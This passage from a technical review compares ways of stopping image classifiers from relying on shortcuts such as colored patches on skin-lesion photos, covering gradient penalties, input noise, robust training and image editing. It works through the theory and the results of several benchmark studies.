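Adding noise and penalizing the gradient gave almost the same results, as the theory predicts. However, combining them gave the lowest error on all three datasets. If the two were fully interchangeable, the combination should have done no better than a well-tuned version of either.

Rifai and colleagues explain what the combination can add. Because a penalty at the training image flattens the output only at that one point, they compute the penalty at a noisy copy of the image and the ordinary loss on the clean one. Averaged over the noise, the penalty is approximately

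$$\lambda\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+(\text{a constant})\cdot\lambda\sigma^2\sum_{d,e}f_{de}^2+\text{further terms}.$$

Penalizing the squared second derivatives discourages the gradient from growing as the input moves away from the training image. Ordinary input noise also penalizes them, but only at order $\sigma^4$. Because the noise no longer enters the ordinary loss, the curvature term that could be positive or negative disappears. The developer can set $\lambda$ and $\sigma^2$ to control the slope and the curvature independently. Confining both the noise and the penalty to a mask over a known shortcut would penalize slope and curvature in that region.

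Camuto and colleagues extended the theory to noise in every layer of a network except the last. Each layer then contributes its own penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to that layer's values. In six-layer networks, they found that the combined penalty was larger than everything the theory leaves out at the start of training, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. When they trained networks on photographs of house numbers with the explicit penalty instead of noise, the test loss followed almost the same course as with noise. Their analysis shows that the penalty suppresses functions that oscillate rapidly as the input changes, most strongly in the layers near the output. For a known shortcut, one reason to confine the noise to the masked pixels is that the values in later layers mix information from the patch and the lesion.

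One experiment found a limit to the small-noise theory. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) describes adding noise to only one input of an image generator while adapting it to detect artifacts in tissue images. By Bishop's argument, this should penalize the generator's sensitivity to that input, and the penalty should grow with the square of the noise level. The measured benefit stayed flat across an eightfold range of noise levels, although the predicted penalty rises by a factor of 64 over that range.

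## Where noise, gradient penalties and full replacement differ

Noise and gradient penalties match only close to the training images. Real shortcuts usually change in one large step. For example, a skin photograph either has a patch or doesn't. A network's output can barely change around every training image, yet its prediction can still reverse when the patch appears or disappears.

### Flat at every training image

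Suppose the shortcut $s$ is 0 on every image with label 0 and 1 on every image with label 1, and the classifier gives label 1 the probability

$$f(s)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(20(s-0.5)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(s-0.5)}}.$$

The output is 0.00005 at $s=0$ and 0.99995 at $s=1$, so the prediction depends entirely on the shortcut. The gradient is $20f(1-f)$, which is only about 0.0009 at both values. It peaks at 5 halfway between them, where there are no training images.

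Small noise also fails to reveal the problem. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to reach five standard deviations to bring the output to one half, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Full replacement does reveal it. If a coin flip sets $s$ for each image, half of the images get the value that belongs to the other label, and the classifier's loss on each of those is about 10. Its average loss rises to about 5, whereas a classifier that ignored $s$ and always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

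How the developer measures the gradient also matters. The log-odds here are $20(s-0.5)$, which have a slope of 20 everywhere, so the penalty of Ross and colleagues, which acts on log-probabilities, would catch this classifier. But a network can flatten its log-odds as well. Many image networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $r(u)=\max(0,u)$. Two of them are enough:

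$$z(s)=-10+40\,r(s-0.25)-40\,r(s-0.75).$$

At $s=0$ both units are off and the log-odds are −10. At $s=1$ both are on, their slopes cancel, and the log-odds are 10. The predictions are the same as before, but the gradient is now exactly zero at both values of $s$. The table gives the average loss of each classifier, including any penalty.

| Training | Sigmoid classifier | ReLU classifier |
|---|---|---|
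| Ordinary | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Noise on the shortcut, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the probability, strength 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.00005 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the log-odds, strength 1,000 | 400,000 | 0.00005 |
| Shortcut replaced by a coin flip | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A function is *saturated* where its gradient is close to zero even though a larger change in the input would move the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output changes by 0.993 but the gradient at the input is 0.034, and warns that saturation can mislead any purely local attribution method. The usual fix, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one. For the sigmoid classifier, the average from $s=0$ to $s=1$ is 0.9999, which is the full change in output. But to choose the baseline, the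 developer has to decide what the image would look like without the patch, and editing the image requires the same decision. The fix is also unreliable in training. When Heo and colleagues penalized integrated gradients on a hard digit test, worst-group accuracy was only 17.6%, compared with 10.5% for standard training.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Their input gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border to the next, so a gradient penalty at a training image constrains only the piece that contains it. The second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the curvature term in the small-noise theory doesn't account for these jumps either.

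### Why a gradient penalty needs a smooth model

Heo and colleagues develop this argument for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits a function by assuming a certain degree of smoothness. The *length scale* sets how far an input has to move before the output can change much. Their model has a core feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$. They fit it to the labels and also require a slope of zero along $x_2$ at every training point. The inverse squared length scale is random, with mean $\alpha/\beta$. Their Theorem 1 then gives a lower bound on how much the output changes when the shortcut moves by $\delta$:

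$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the order of". The only way to shrink the right-hand side for every input is to make $\alpha/\beta$ small, which means long length scales and a very smooth function.

The bound can't hold for every dataset. If all the labels were zero, for example, the fitted function would be zero everywhere and moving the shortcut would change nothing. The proof also assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to any training point. It is safer to read the theorem as a claim about how the leftover sensitivity scales with smoothness.

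An exactly solvable case with two training points supports that reading. The label, core feature and shortcut are all $+1$ in one point and all $-1$ in the other, and the fitted function must match both labels. The table shows its output for a new input with a core feature of $+1$ and a shortcut of $-1$, where the right answer is $+1$.

| Length scale | Labels only | Labels and zero slope along the shortcut |
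|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.98 |

Smoothness alone doesn't help, because the new input is equally far from both training points. The zero-slope condition hardly helps when the length scale is short. Smoothness and the zero-slope condition together make the function follow the core feature.

However, the function also has to be smooth along the core feature, so it may miss fine detail in the lesion. A Gaussian process could avoid this with a separate length scale for each input. Heo and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that neural networks have no such setting, and weight decay smooths the whole model. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* likewise reports that regularization sometimes suppresses the causal features along with the shortcut.

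For two-layer ReLU networks whose gradients on the shortcut are zero at the training points, Heo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the effect of changing the shortcut. The limit grows with the size of the network's weights, so small weights are enough to contain the shortcut, but large weights don't prove that the network uses it. The ReLU classifier above shows the danger of large weights, since it needs output weights of 40 to jump between its two flat regions.

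They also trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, where the horizontal position was the core feature and the vertical position was the shortcut. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was vertical at every training point but curved between them, so moving a point up or down could change its predicted class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. Training with *interval bounds* computes limits on the network's outputs over a range of shortcut values, then trains on the worst case within those limits. This method gave nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

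### Covering the values that matter

Theorem 2 explains why that works. Heo and colleagues count an input as covered if the trained model's loss on it is below a small threshold. They define $C$ as the largest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest covered one. For a Gaussian process,

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},$$

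where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to a training point and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. Better coverage lowers the bound without making the model smoother. The definition of $C$ leaves out one condition that the proof needs, which is that the covered input must have the same core feature. Otherwise a perfectly confounded dataset could have $C=0$, because images from the other class would cover the missing shortcut value.

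In the example where $s$ is 0 or 1, consider an image with label 1 and $s=1$. Noise of up to 0.1 covers values down to 0.9, so the swapped value $s=0$ is still 0.9 away from the nearest covered value. Setting $s$ by a coin flip puts both values into training, so no gap remains if the network fits them. The network's behavior at $s=0.5$ then doesn't matter, as long as that value never occurs in use. A patch in a color that the replacement images lacked could still cause errors.

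The two theorems don't allow a fair comparison, since one gives a lower bound for penalties and the other an upper bound for robust training. Theorem 2 also assumes good coverage, and achieving it is the hard part. Heo and colleagues used a digit test in which a decoy that reveals the label fills half of each image, and trained against the worst change they could find within a limit per pixel. Standard training had an average accuracy of 15.1%. Limits of 0.0001 and 0.1 gave 16.5% and 19.1%, so limits that small barely helped. Accuracy rose to 62.5% with a limit of 1 and 74.6% with a limit of 2, but fell to 57.0% with a limit of 5.

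Even training with larger changes can leave the network dependent on the patch. Heo and colleagues filled the patches in benign ISIC images with each image's average color, so they looked like skin. Accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained against changes found by a step-by-step search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for networks trained with interval bounds. Results varied by about 17 points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The search may do worse because it can miss the most damaging change, while interval bounds account for every change within the limit.

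A developer with edited images can also penalize the difference between the outputs for an original and its swapped copy. For the sigmoid and ReLU classifiers, that difference is almost 1. This consistency penalty can use unlabeled data. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) compares it with ordinary training on edited copies, in a system that generates audio for video. With labels for every example, the two performed about equally well. When only 2% of the examples had labels, the error was 0.0036 with the consistency penalty and 0.0055 with edited copies alone. Imposing consistency only on the network's internal representation, and not on its output, left an error of 0.0140 even with full labels.

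Large swaps are also useful for testing. Xing and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers on data with increasingly strong correlations between the camera view and fluid around the lungs. They generated copies of the test images with the other view. As the correlation rose, performance on the copies fell toward chance, while performance on the originals declined more gradually.

### Too many pixels for random noise

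Random noise also fails when many pixels carry the same shortcut, because a model can average it away. In Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues, $D$ shortcut pixels all equal the label exactly, and one core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/K$. A linear regression trains on copies with independent noise of variance 1 on every shortcut pixel. It learns the weights

$$w_{\text{pixel}}=\frac{1}{D+K},\qquad w_{\text{core}}=\frac{K}{D+K}.$$

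With $K=10$ and $D=100$, each pixel has a weight of 0.009, but the pixel weights sum to 0.909, compared with 0.091 for the core feature. If the true label is $+1$ and the shortcut points to $-1$, the prediction is about −0.82.

The result depends on how strong the noise is. The proof in the appendix sets the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to 1 "without loss of generality", but for other values the shortcut's share of the weight is

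$$\frac{D}{D+K\sigma^2}.$$

| Noise variance | Shortcut's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

The proof also leaves out the loss on the clean images, which the training method includes. If the clean and noisy losses count equally, the noise is half as effective, and the share at a variance of 1 rises to 95%.

Stronger noise therefore solves the problem in this model, but its variance has to grow with the number of pixels, so in a large region the noise nearly replaces the original content. Replacing the pixels with content unrelated to the label gives them zero weight, however many there are.

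An exact worst-case search would also avoid this weakness, because the pixel changes would not cancel. Heo and colleagues argue that real searches become less exact as the number of pixels grows, and they recommend adding a gradient penalty.

On the hard digit test, the gradient penalty and interval bounds complemented each other. The gradient penalty made the network insensitive to almost everything. The typical gradient on the decoy fell to 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit. Interval bounds preserved the network's response to the digit but left some response to the decoy. The typical decoy gradient was 6.7, which was only 5% of the digit gradient. Combining the two methods made both the decoy gradient and its ratio to the digit gradient low.

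### Penalizing the steepest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, try to fix the gradient penalty itself. They look for the largest gradient anywhere in a neighborhood of the training image, moving only the masked pixels, and penalize that:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

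For the sigmoid classifier at $s=0$, the largest gradient is 0.007 within a distance of 0.1, 0.35 within 0.3 and 5 within 0.5, so the neighborhood has to be big enough to reach the steep part of the sigmoid.

If the masked gradient is at most $\delta^\star$ throughout the neighborhood, the mean value theorem implies that changing the masked pixels by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta^\star\epsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, $\delta^\star\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$, which is therefore also true, but their proof wrongly assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivative. A function with many tiny ripples can have a small gradient and a huge second derivative.

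Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. One samples random changes inside the mask and keeps the worst, another searches step by step, and the third uses interval bounds to compute an upper limit on the gradient. According to the published version, the interval method needs the least computation, but its limits become too loose to be useful on large networks.

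Implementing the formulas for all three as written would penalize how much the gradient changes within the neighborhood, not how large it is. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so it would receive no penalty however heavily it relied on the patch. Adding the ordinary gradient penalty at the training image would fix this, because no gradient nearby can be larger than the gradient at the image plus the largest change.

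Ghitu and colleagues tested the methods on several datasets. The digit dataset was Decoy MNIST. One set of skin images had similar colored squares in the corners, and each film review began with a word that gave away its label. In the plant images, the shortcut was the background behind the leaf. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Digits | Skin with squares | Film reviews | ISIC | Plants |
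|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Interval bounds on the output, plus gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | – | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Worst gradient, random samples | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Worst gradient, search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Worst gradient, interval bounds | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

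At least one version beat the ordinary gradient penalty on every dataset, but no version was always best. The interval method's lead over the older combined method on ISIC is well within the variation between runs, and the results of random sampling varied by 29 points on the plant dataset. For the film reviews, the neighborhood consisted of texts with some of the suspicious words replaced, so the penalty already involved editing the data.

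The comparison doesn't include randomizing the masked region, which reached 98.9% average accuracy on the digits in the *Typology* experiments, though with a different network. The best result here was 97.0%. The new penalty is better than older penalties, but these results give no reason to prefer it when a developer can replace the shortcut.

### Better masks or more masks

Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of training images with masks while leaving weight decay unchanged. On the digits, the older methods' accuracy did not change with the share of masks, but it dropped quickly when they changed the weight decay. Weight decay seemed to account for much of the benefit that researchers had credited to the masks. This fits the theory of Heo and colleagues, in which a gradient penalty depends on a smooth model. It may also help explain why penalties have seemed to need so few masks.

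The interval version of the new penalty worked on the digits without weight decay. Its worst-group accuracy held as masks became scarcer and collapsed only when there were none. When the researchers reduced weight decay in step with the share of masks, the ordinary gradient penalty lost accuracy quickly. But the interval version's accuracy dropped sharply when they changed the network's size from the one they had tuned the penalty for.

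Ghitu and colleagues then damaged the masks in four ways. Enlarging them did the most harm, because the penalty then covered part of the core feature. Shifting them or putting them in the wrong place also hurt, while shrinking them made little difference. They report that the older methods lost accuracy at almost the same rate for every type of damage, which again suggests that these methods relied more on weight decay than on the masks.

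Ghitu and colleagues conclude that developers should put mask quality before quantity. For a penalty, that mainly means keeping the mask off the core feature, even if it misses part of the shortcut. For replacement, covering the whole shortcut matters more, as the *Typology* tests with half-sized masks showed. Developers should therefore draw a replacement mask generously, as Nauta and colleagues did, but stop where the lesion begins.

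## What the benchmark comparisons found

In theory, a gradient penalty is weak when the shortcut changes in one large step, and random noise is weak when the shortcut fills many pixels. Four studies published between 2022 and 2026 compared penalties with methods that change the data. Their rankings differ, partly because each study changed the data in a different way.

### Penalties and noise with the same masks

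Heo and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct comparison. They gave the same masks to every method except group DRO. In the digit test, each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a decoy of equal size whose color revealed the digit. The digit and decoy swapped sides at random, so a network couldn't ignore one side. In the test images, the decoy's color indicated a different digit. The plant test used photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, and the shortcut was the nutrient solution behind the leaf. The researchers had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they filled the test backgrounds with the average color of the training images. The third test used ISIC.

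The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. Adversarial noise is the most damaging change that a step-by-step search can find inside the mask. Rieger and colleagues designed the decomposition penalty.

| Training | Digits | Plants | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Decomposition penalty | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
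| Averaged random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial noise plus gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds plus gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

As the theory predicts, random noise did badly on the digits, where the shortcut fills half of the image. It did better on the plants, which surprised Heo and colleagues. They suggest that the background cues were so unstable that a little noise destroyed them. Adversarial noise beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets. Its 10-point lead on the plants is reliable, because results there varied by less than two points between runs. Its 4-point lead on ISIC is less certain, because the penalty's results had a standard deviation of 7.4.

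"Worst group" has an unusual meaning in the first two columns, digits and plants. The groups there were the labels alone, so the worst group is the digit or leaf type with the lowest accuracy. On the digits, group DRO had no counterexamples to upweight, because the decoy matched the label on every training image. Its 28.1% is therefore not evidence of how it performs when counterexamples exist.

Even that number is doubtful, because an appendix table lists the same average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and standard deviations for a gradient penalty of strength 10. One of the two entries is probably a copying error. In the same table, no setting of the gradient penalty gets above 36.2%, although the main result is 46.2%. Heo and colleagues also tuned weight decay for the penalty, which may explain the difference.

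### What changed on the skin images

The ISIC results are less impressive when broken down by group. The last column below averages the two groups without patches.

| Training | Benign with patch | Benign without patch | Malignant | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5% | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | 63.2% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 68.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
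| Averaged random noise | 97.8% | 62.3% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial noise | 99.0% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial noise plus gradient penalty | 98.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

(The worst-group figures in the first table can be lower than any figure here, because the worst group differed between runs.)

Every correction made the network miss more cancers. The gradient penalty gained 11 points on unpatched benign lesions and lost 16 on malignant ones. This is roughly what should happen when a network stops using the patch. If a patch indicates a benign lesion, its absence is weak evidence of cancer, and a network that uses this evidence will call too many unpatched lesions malignant. A network that stops using it raises fewer false alarms but also detects fewer cancers.

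But a developer could get much the same result by raising the threshold for calling a lesion malignant, without changing how the network responds to patches. The last column shows that the networks' ability to tell unpatched lesions apart barely changed. Worst-group accuracy on ISIC therefore can't distinguish a network that ignores the patch from one with a stricter threshold. A test that changes the patch can tell the two apart. When the researchers filled in the patches on benign images, the network trained on adversarial noise lost 37 points on those images.

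### How far the advantage extends

In another test on the plant images, Heo and colleagues added noise to the test backgrounds instead of filling them with one color. With weak noise, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% for the gradient penalty and 67.2% for the penalty combined with adversarial noise. With the strongest noise, the figures fell to 34.8% and 50.8%. This fits the argument that a gradient penalty at the training images limits the model's response only to small changes.

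They also used about 600 photographs from six ImageNet classes, with masks over the parts that people had judged irrelevant. For this test, they started from a pretrained network.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise in irrelevant regions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| Adversarial noise plus gradient penalty | 94.6% | 93.8% |

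Noise lowered the standard network's accuracy by 8.9 points and the penalized network's by 6.1. But the penalty reduced ordinary accuracy so much that the penalized network still did worse than the standard one, both with and without noise.

The comparison has important limits. On the digits, the validation images had misleading decoys like those in the test images, so Heo and colleagues could tune every method on data in which the shortcut fails, which many developers don't have. Except in the ImageNet test, Heo and colleagues used small networks without pretraining, which they think may explain why the decomposition penalty did worse than in its original experiments. They also designed the hard digit test because all the methods did equally well on the original Decoy MNIST, where the square is small.

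The study shows that adversarial noise usually works better than a penalty. Its biggest omission is a comparison between penalties and full replacement, the strongest data change. On the digits, a developer could paste in decoys from randomly chosen images, and the color would no longer reveal the label.

### Rebalancing photographs with edited copies

SPIRE (Plumb et al., 2022) makes larger edits, adding or removing whole objects. In the earlier tennis racket example, 90 images show both a racket and a person, 10 show only a racket, 10 show only a person, and 90 show neither.

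Let $p$ be the share of images with a person that also contain a racket, here 0.9. When $p$ is above one half, SPIRE makes four kinds of edited copy, each from a share

$$\frac{2p-1}{2p}$$

of the images in a large group. At $p=0.9$ the share is 44%, or 40 of the 90 images.

| Edit | Starting group | New group | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the person | Both | Racket only | 40 |
| Remove the racket | Both | Person only | 40 |
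| Add a racket | Neither | Racket only | 40 |
| Add a person | Neither | Person only | 40 |

Each small group gains 80 images, so all four groups now have 90. SPIRE covers removed objects with gray boxes. Half of the images with a gray box contain a racket, as do half of the images with a pasted object, so neither edit predicts whether an image contains a racket.

A shortcut can also correlate negatively with the label. One network had learned that a cat in the picture meant there was no necktie. Such a dataset might have 10 pictures with both objects, 90 with each object alone and 10 with neither. SPIRE evens out the groups by adding objects to make more "both" pictures and removing objects to make more "neither" pictures. As a result, every picture with a pasted object contains the target object and no picture with a gray box does. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that this could create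 a new shortcut.

### Penalties on photographs of everyday objects

For a controlled test, Plumb and colleagues used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with an outline around each object. They chose 13 pairs of objects and built training sets of 2,000 images, with $p$ ranging from 0.025 to 0.975. A strong correlation didn't always produce a shortcut. Accuracy hardly fell for five of the pairs as $p$ approached 1, so the researchers kept only the other eight.

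The benchmark comparison tested SPIRE against the gradient penalty, the decomposition penalty and three other methods, measuring accuracy with all four groups weighted equally. It used only unedited photographs, so a network could not do well by recognizing gray boxes. The graphs show results averaged over the eight pairs, with eight runs for each pair.

SPIRE was the most accurate method when $p$ was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Between 0.4 and 0.6, no method made much difference, probably because the shortcuts were weak. Most of the older methods helped only when $p$ was at least 0.9. Neither penalty helped with negative shortcuts. Feature splitting, which trains half of a network's features to recognize objects outside their usual context, was the only older method that did, and it helped only slightly.

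Plumb and colleagues also measured how much accuracy depended on the second object, for example by comparing accuracy on rackets with and without a person. Apart from SPIRE, only two methods substantially reduced these gaps. Both edited images, and both lowered balanced accuracy when $p$ was below 0.9. A good detector should change its answer when someone removes the racket from a picture of a racket and a person, but networks trained with either penalty did so less often than the uncorrected network.

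Plumb and colleagues suggest that a penalty may interfere with learning, or that its effect may be too local to matter, a concern Heo and colleagues later developed in theory. Tuning may also explain the penalties' poor results, because Plumb and colleagues chose the settings for every method on a single pair, bottles and people, at $p=0.95$. A penalty strength that works for a strong positive shortcut may be wrong for a negative one, so these results are weaker evidence against penalties than they first appear.

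SPIRE's other results cover more realistic problems. They use average precision on balanced groups, which summarizes how precise a detector is as it finds more of the target images.

| Task | Uncorrected | SPIRE | Feature splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 shortcuts in the full COCO collection | 46.2 | 47.3 | 44.7 |
| Runways and streets, with airplanes as the shortcut | 48.9 | 83.2 | 47.8 |
| ISIC, with colored patches as the shortcut | 71.0 | 76.4 | 68.0 |

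The gain on runways is large because the network depended heavily on airplanes. Removing them from runway pictures changed half of its predictions. In the full collection, SPIRE had to correct many shortcuts at once, and the average gain was about one point. The ISIC result relies partly on edited test images because there were too few malignant lesions with patches. Plumb and colleagues left the penalties out of all three tests because feature splitting had been the best older method on average. The table therefore supports editing but does not show how penalties would have performed.

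### Penalties and edited copies in interactive learning

The gradient penalty looks much stronger in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, which compares ways for a person to correct a model's explanations. On the digit and clothing images with gray squares described earlier, the penalty matched training on edited copies when the masks were correct and far outperformed it when the masks were half-sized.

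The same experiments include a check that few other comparisons have. The researchers moved the masks to a small rectangle that covered neither the square nor the middle of the picture. A method that really uses the masks should then have little effect. The table shows the change in test accuracy from standard training, in percentage points.

| Method | Digits, correct masks | Digits, meaningless masks | Clothing, correct masks | Clothing, meaningless masks |
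|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Edited copies | +20.0 | +0.3 | +29.4 | −1.2 |
| Decomposition penalty | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| Influence-function penalty | +20.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | −37.3 |

The gradient penalty and the edited copies passed. The decomposition penalty improved performance on the digits almost as much with meaningless masks as with correct ones, so most of its benefit must have come from something other than the location of the shortcut. The penalty may simply have smoothed the network, as weight decay seemed to do in Ghitu and colleagues' experiments. The influence-function penalty, which uses second derivatives to explain predictions, performed best on the digits with correct masks but made the network much worse with meaningless ones.

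Neither remedy improved accuracy on the ISIC skin images. Standard training reached 88.4%, the gradient penalty 88.1% and edited copies 87.5%. The researchers had removed all patched images from the test set to keep out the known shortcut, but those were the images on which a patch could mislead the network, so the test could easily miss an improvement.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to editing, because the original images stayed in the training set beside the edited copies, as in CAIPI. A developer who has a mask for every image can replace the originals with the edited copies. The researchers also did not try combining the two approaches, although they suggest that a penalty could make up for the weakness of edited copies when masks are incomplete.

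### Few images and strong confounding

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study is the newest of the four and has the harshest conditions. Most tasks had only 8 or 16 counterexamples among 800 training images, and every method had to correct a network that had already learned the shortcut.

Their explanation penalty, RR-ClArC, works inside the network and needs shortcut labels instead of masks. Let $a$ be the activations of a hidden layer for one image. Within one class, the method compares the activations of images with and without the shortcut to find a direction $v$ that represents it. It then adds

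$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

to the loss, which discourages the output from changing when the activations move along $v$. This makes it possible to penalize shortcuts such as a color cast, which have no separate region to mask. A related method, P-ClArC, removes the component along $v$ from the activations.

Delzer and Bender also tested the two reweighting methods and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds generated images with labels from a teacher. The table shows their results averaged over datasets. The last two columns cover only the five datasets for which they could infer usable shortcut labels from attribution maps.

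| Method | Average group, all nine | Worst group, all nine | Average group, five with true labels | Average group, five with inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7% | 22.3% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

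The penalty did clearly better than reweighting, and adding generated images did better still. CFKD had a higher average group accuracy than the penalty on seven of the nine datasets, but its lead in worst-group accuracy was only three points. CFKD also didn't always help. On one version of the tissue images from two hospitals, it left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR had the highest average group accuracy there, at 81.8%.

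There are two reasons to be cautious about CFKD's lead. Bender co-developed the method, so a test by researchers with no stake in it would be more convincing. CFKD also had a teacher, a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert and decided whether each generated image had really changed class. The other methods had shortcut labels but no such teacher. The study didn't test a mask-based gradient penalty or replacement of a masked region, so it doesn't show how those two compare.

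### Choosing settings with two images

In most of the tasks, the validation set had only two images from each minority group. A network with 50% accuracy on a minority group has a one-in-four chance of classifying both images correctly. After a search over many settings, the best validation score may therefore be due to chance.

This is a bigger problem for methods with many settings. Delzer and Bender had to tune only the weight decay for group DRO, but for RR-ClArC they had to choose a layer, a way to compute the direction, a form of the loss and a strength between 0.1 and 10 million. Small changes could have drastic effects, and settings that worked well on one dataset often failed on another.

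The effect of inferred labels shows how unstable the results were. On images of squares with varying brightness, the inferred labels were almost perfect, yet the penalty's average group accuracy rose from 79.6% with true labels to 86.8% with inferred ones. On smiling faces, where many of the inferred minority labels were wrong, it fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. Another network trained with the penalty would have done about as well as the best network with true labels, but it was not selected because it ranked twelfth on the validation images.

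On the ovarian follicles, which had more minority images, the penalty with inferred labels scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. CFKD avoided part of this problem because Delzer and Bender decided when to stop it based on how often the teacher agreed with the network about generated images. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better model selection rather than the added images.

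### When a penalty adds to a data change

Only Heo and colleagues tested the same data change with and without a penalty. Adding the gradient penalty to adversarial noise raised worst-group accuracy on the digits from 51.4% to 95.8%. It raised accuracy on ISIC by 3 points, less than the variation between runs, and lowered it on the plants by 2 points. With interval bounds, the penalty added 47 points on the digits, 6 on the plants and 1 on ISIC.

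On the digits, the combination of adversarial noise and an explanation penalty needed both parts to be reasonably strong. The best setting allowed each pixel to change by up to 3 and used a penalty strength of 1. Reducing the penalty strength to 0.0001 lowered worst-group accuracy to 57.2%, and reducing the pixel limit to 0.0001 lowered it to 40.1%. Even the decomposition penalty, which did nothing on its own, raised the result with adversarial noise from 51.4% to 64.2%. In a small vision transformer, however, adding a penalty on attention maps to adversarial noise improved the result by only 2 points, which was within the variation between runs.

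The gain was probably large because the noise was an incomplete edit. Some of the color information survived, so the network could still learn to use the decoy, and the penalty discouraged this. Full replacement removes that information, so adding a penalty helps little. In the *Typology* experiments, training on edited copies alone brought accuracy on the digits to the level of a network that never saw the squares.

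A penalty should therefore help most when masks miss part of the shortcut, when only some images have masks, or when the edit leaves part of the signal behind. The results with half-sized masks support this indirectly, but none of the four studies trained networks on fully replaced regions with and without a penalty. A penalty also takes extra computation. On ISIC, training with adversarial noise took 4.9 times as long as standard training, and adding the gradient penalty raised that to 7.0 times.

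## Whether edited images introduce new shortcuts

Removing a shortcut from an image means putting something else in its place, such as a gray ellipse, a blur or a patch of artificial skin. If the replacement appears more often with one label, a network can learn to use it just as it used the original shortcut.

### When the cover predicts "benign"

Suppose a developer covers every color patch in ISIC with a gray ellipse and changes nothing else.

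| Training images | Benign | Malignant | Share benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a gray ellipse | 8,973 | 0 | 100% |
| Without one | 10,325 | 2,506 | 80.5% |

These counts are the same as before the edit, with "ellipse" in place of "patch". In the simplified classifier with score $ws+g(x)$, $s$ now represents the ellipse, and training lowers $w$ for the same reason as before.

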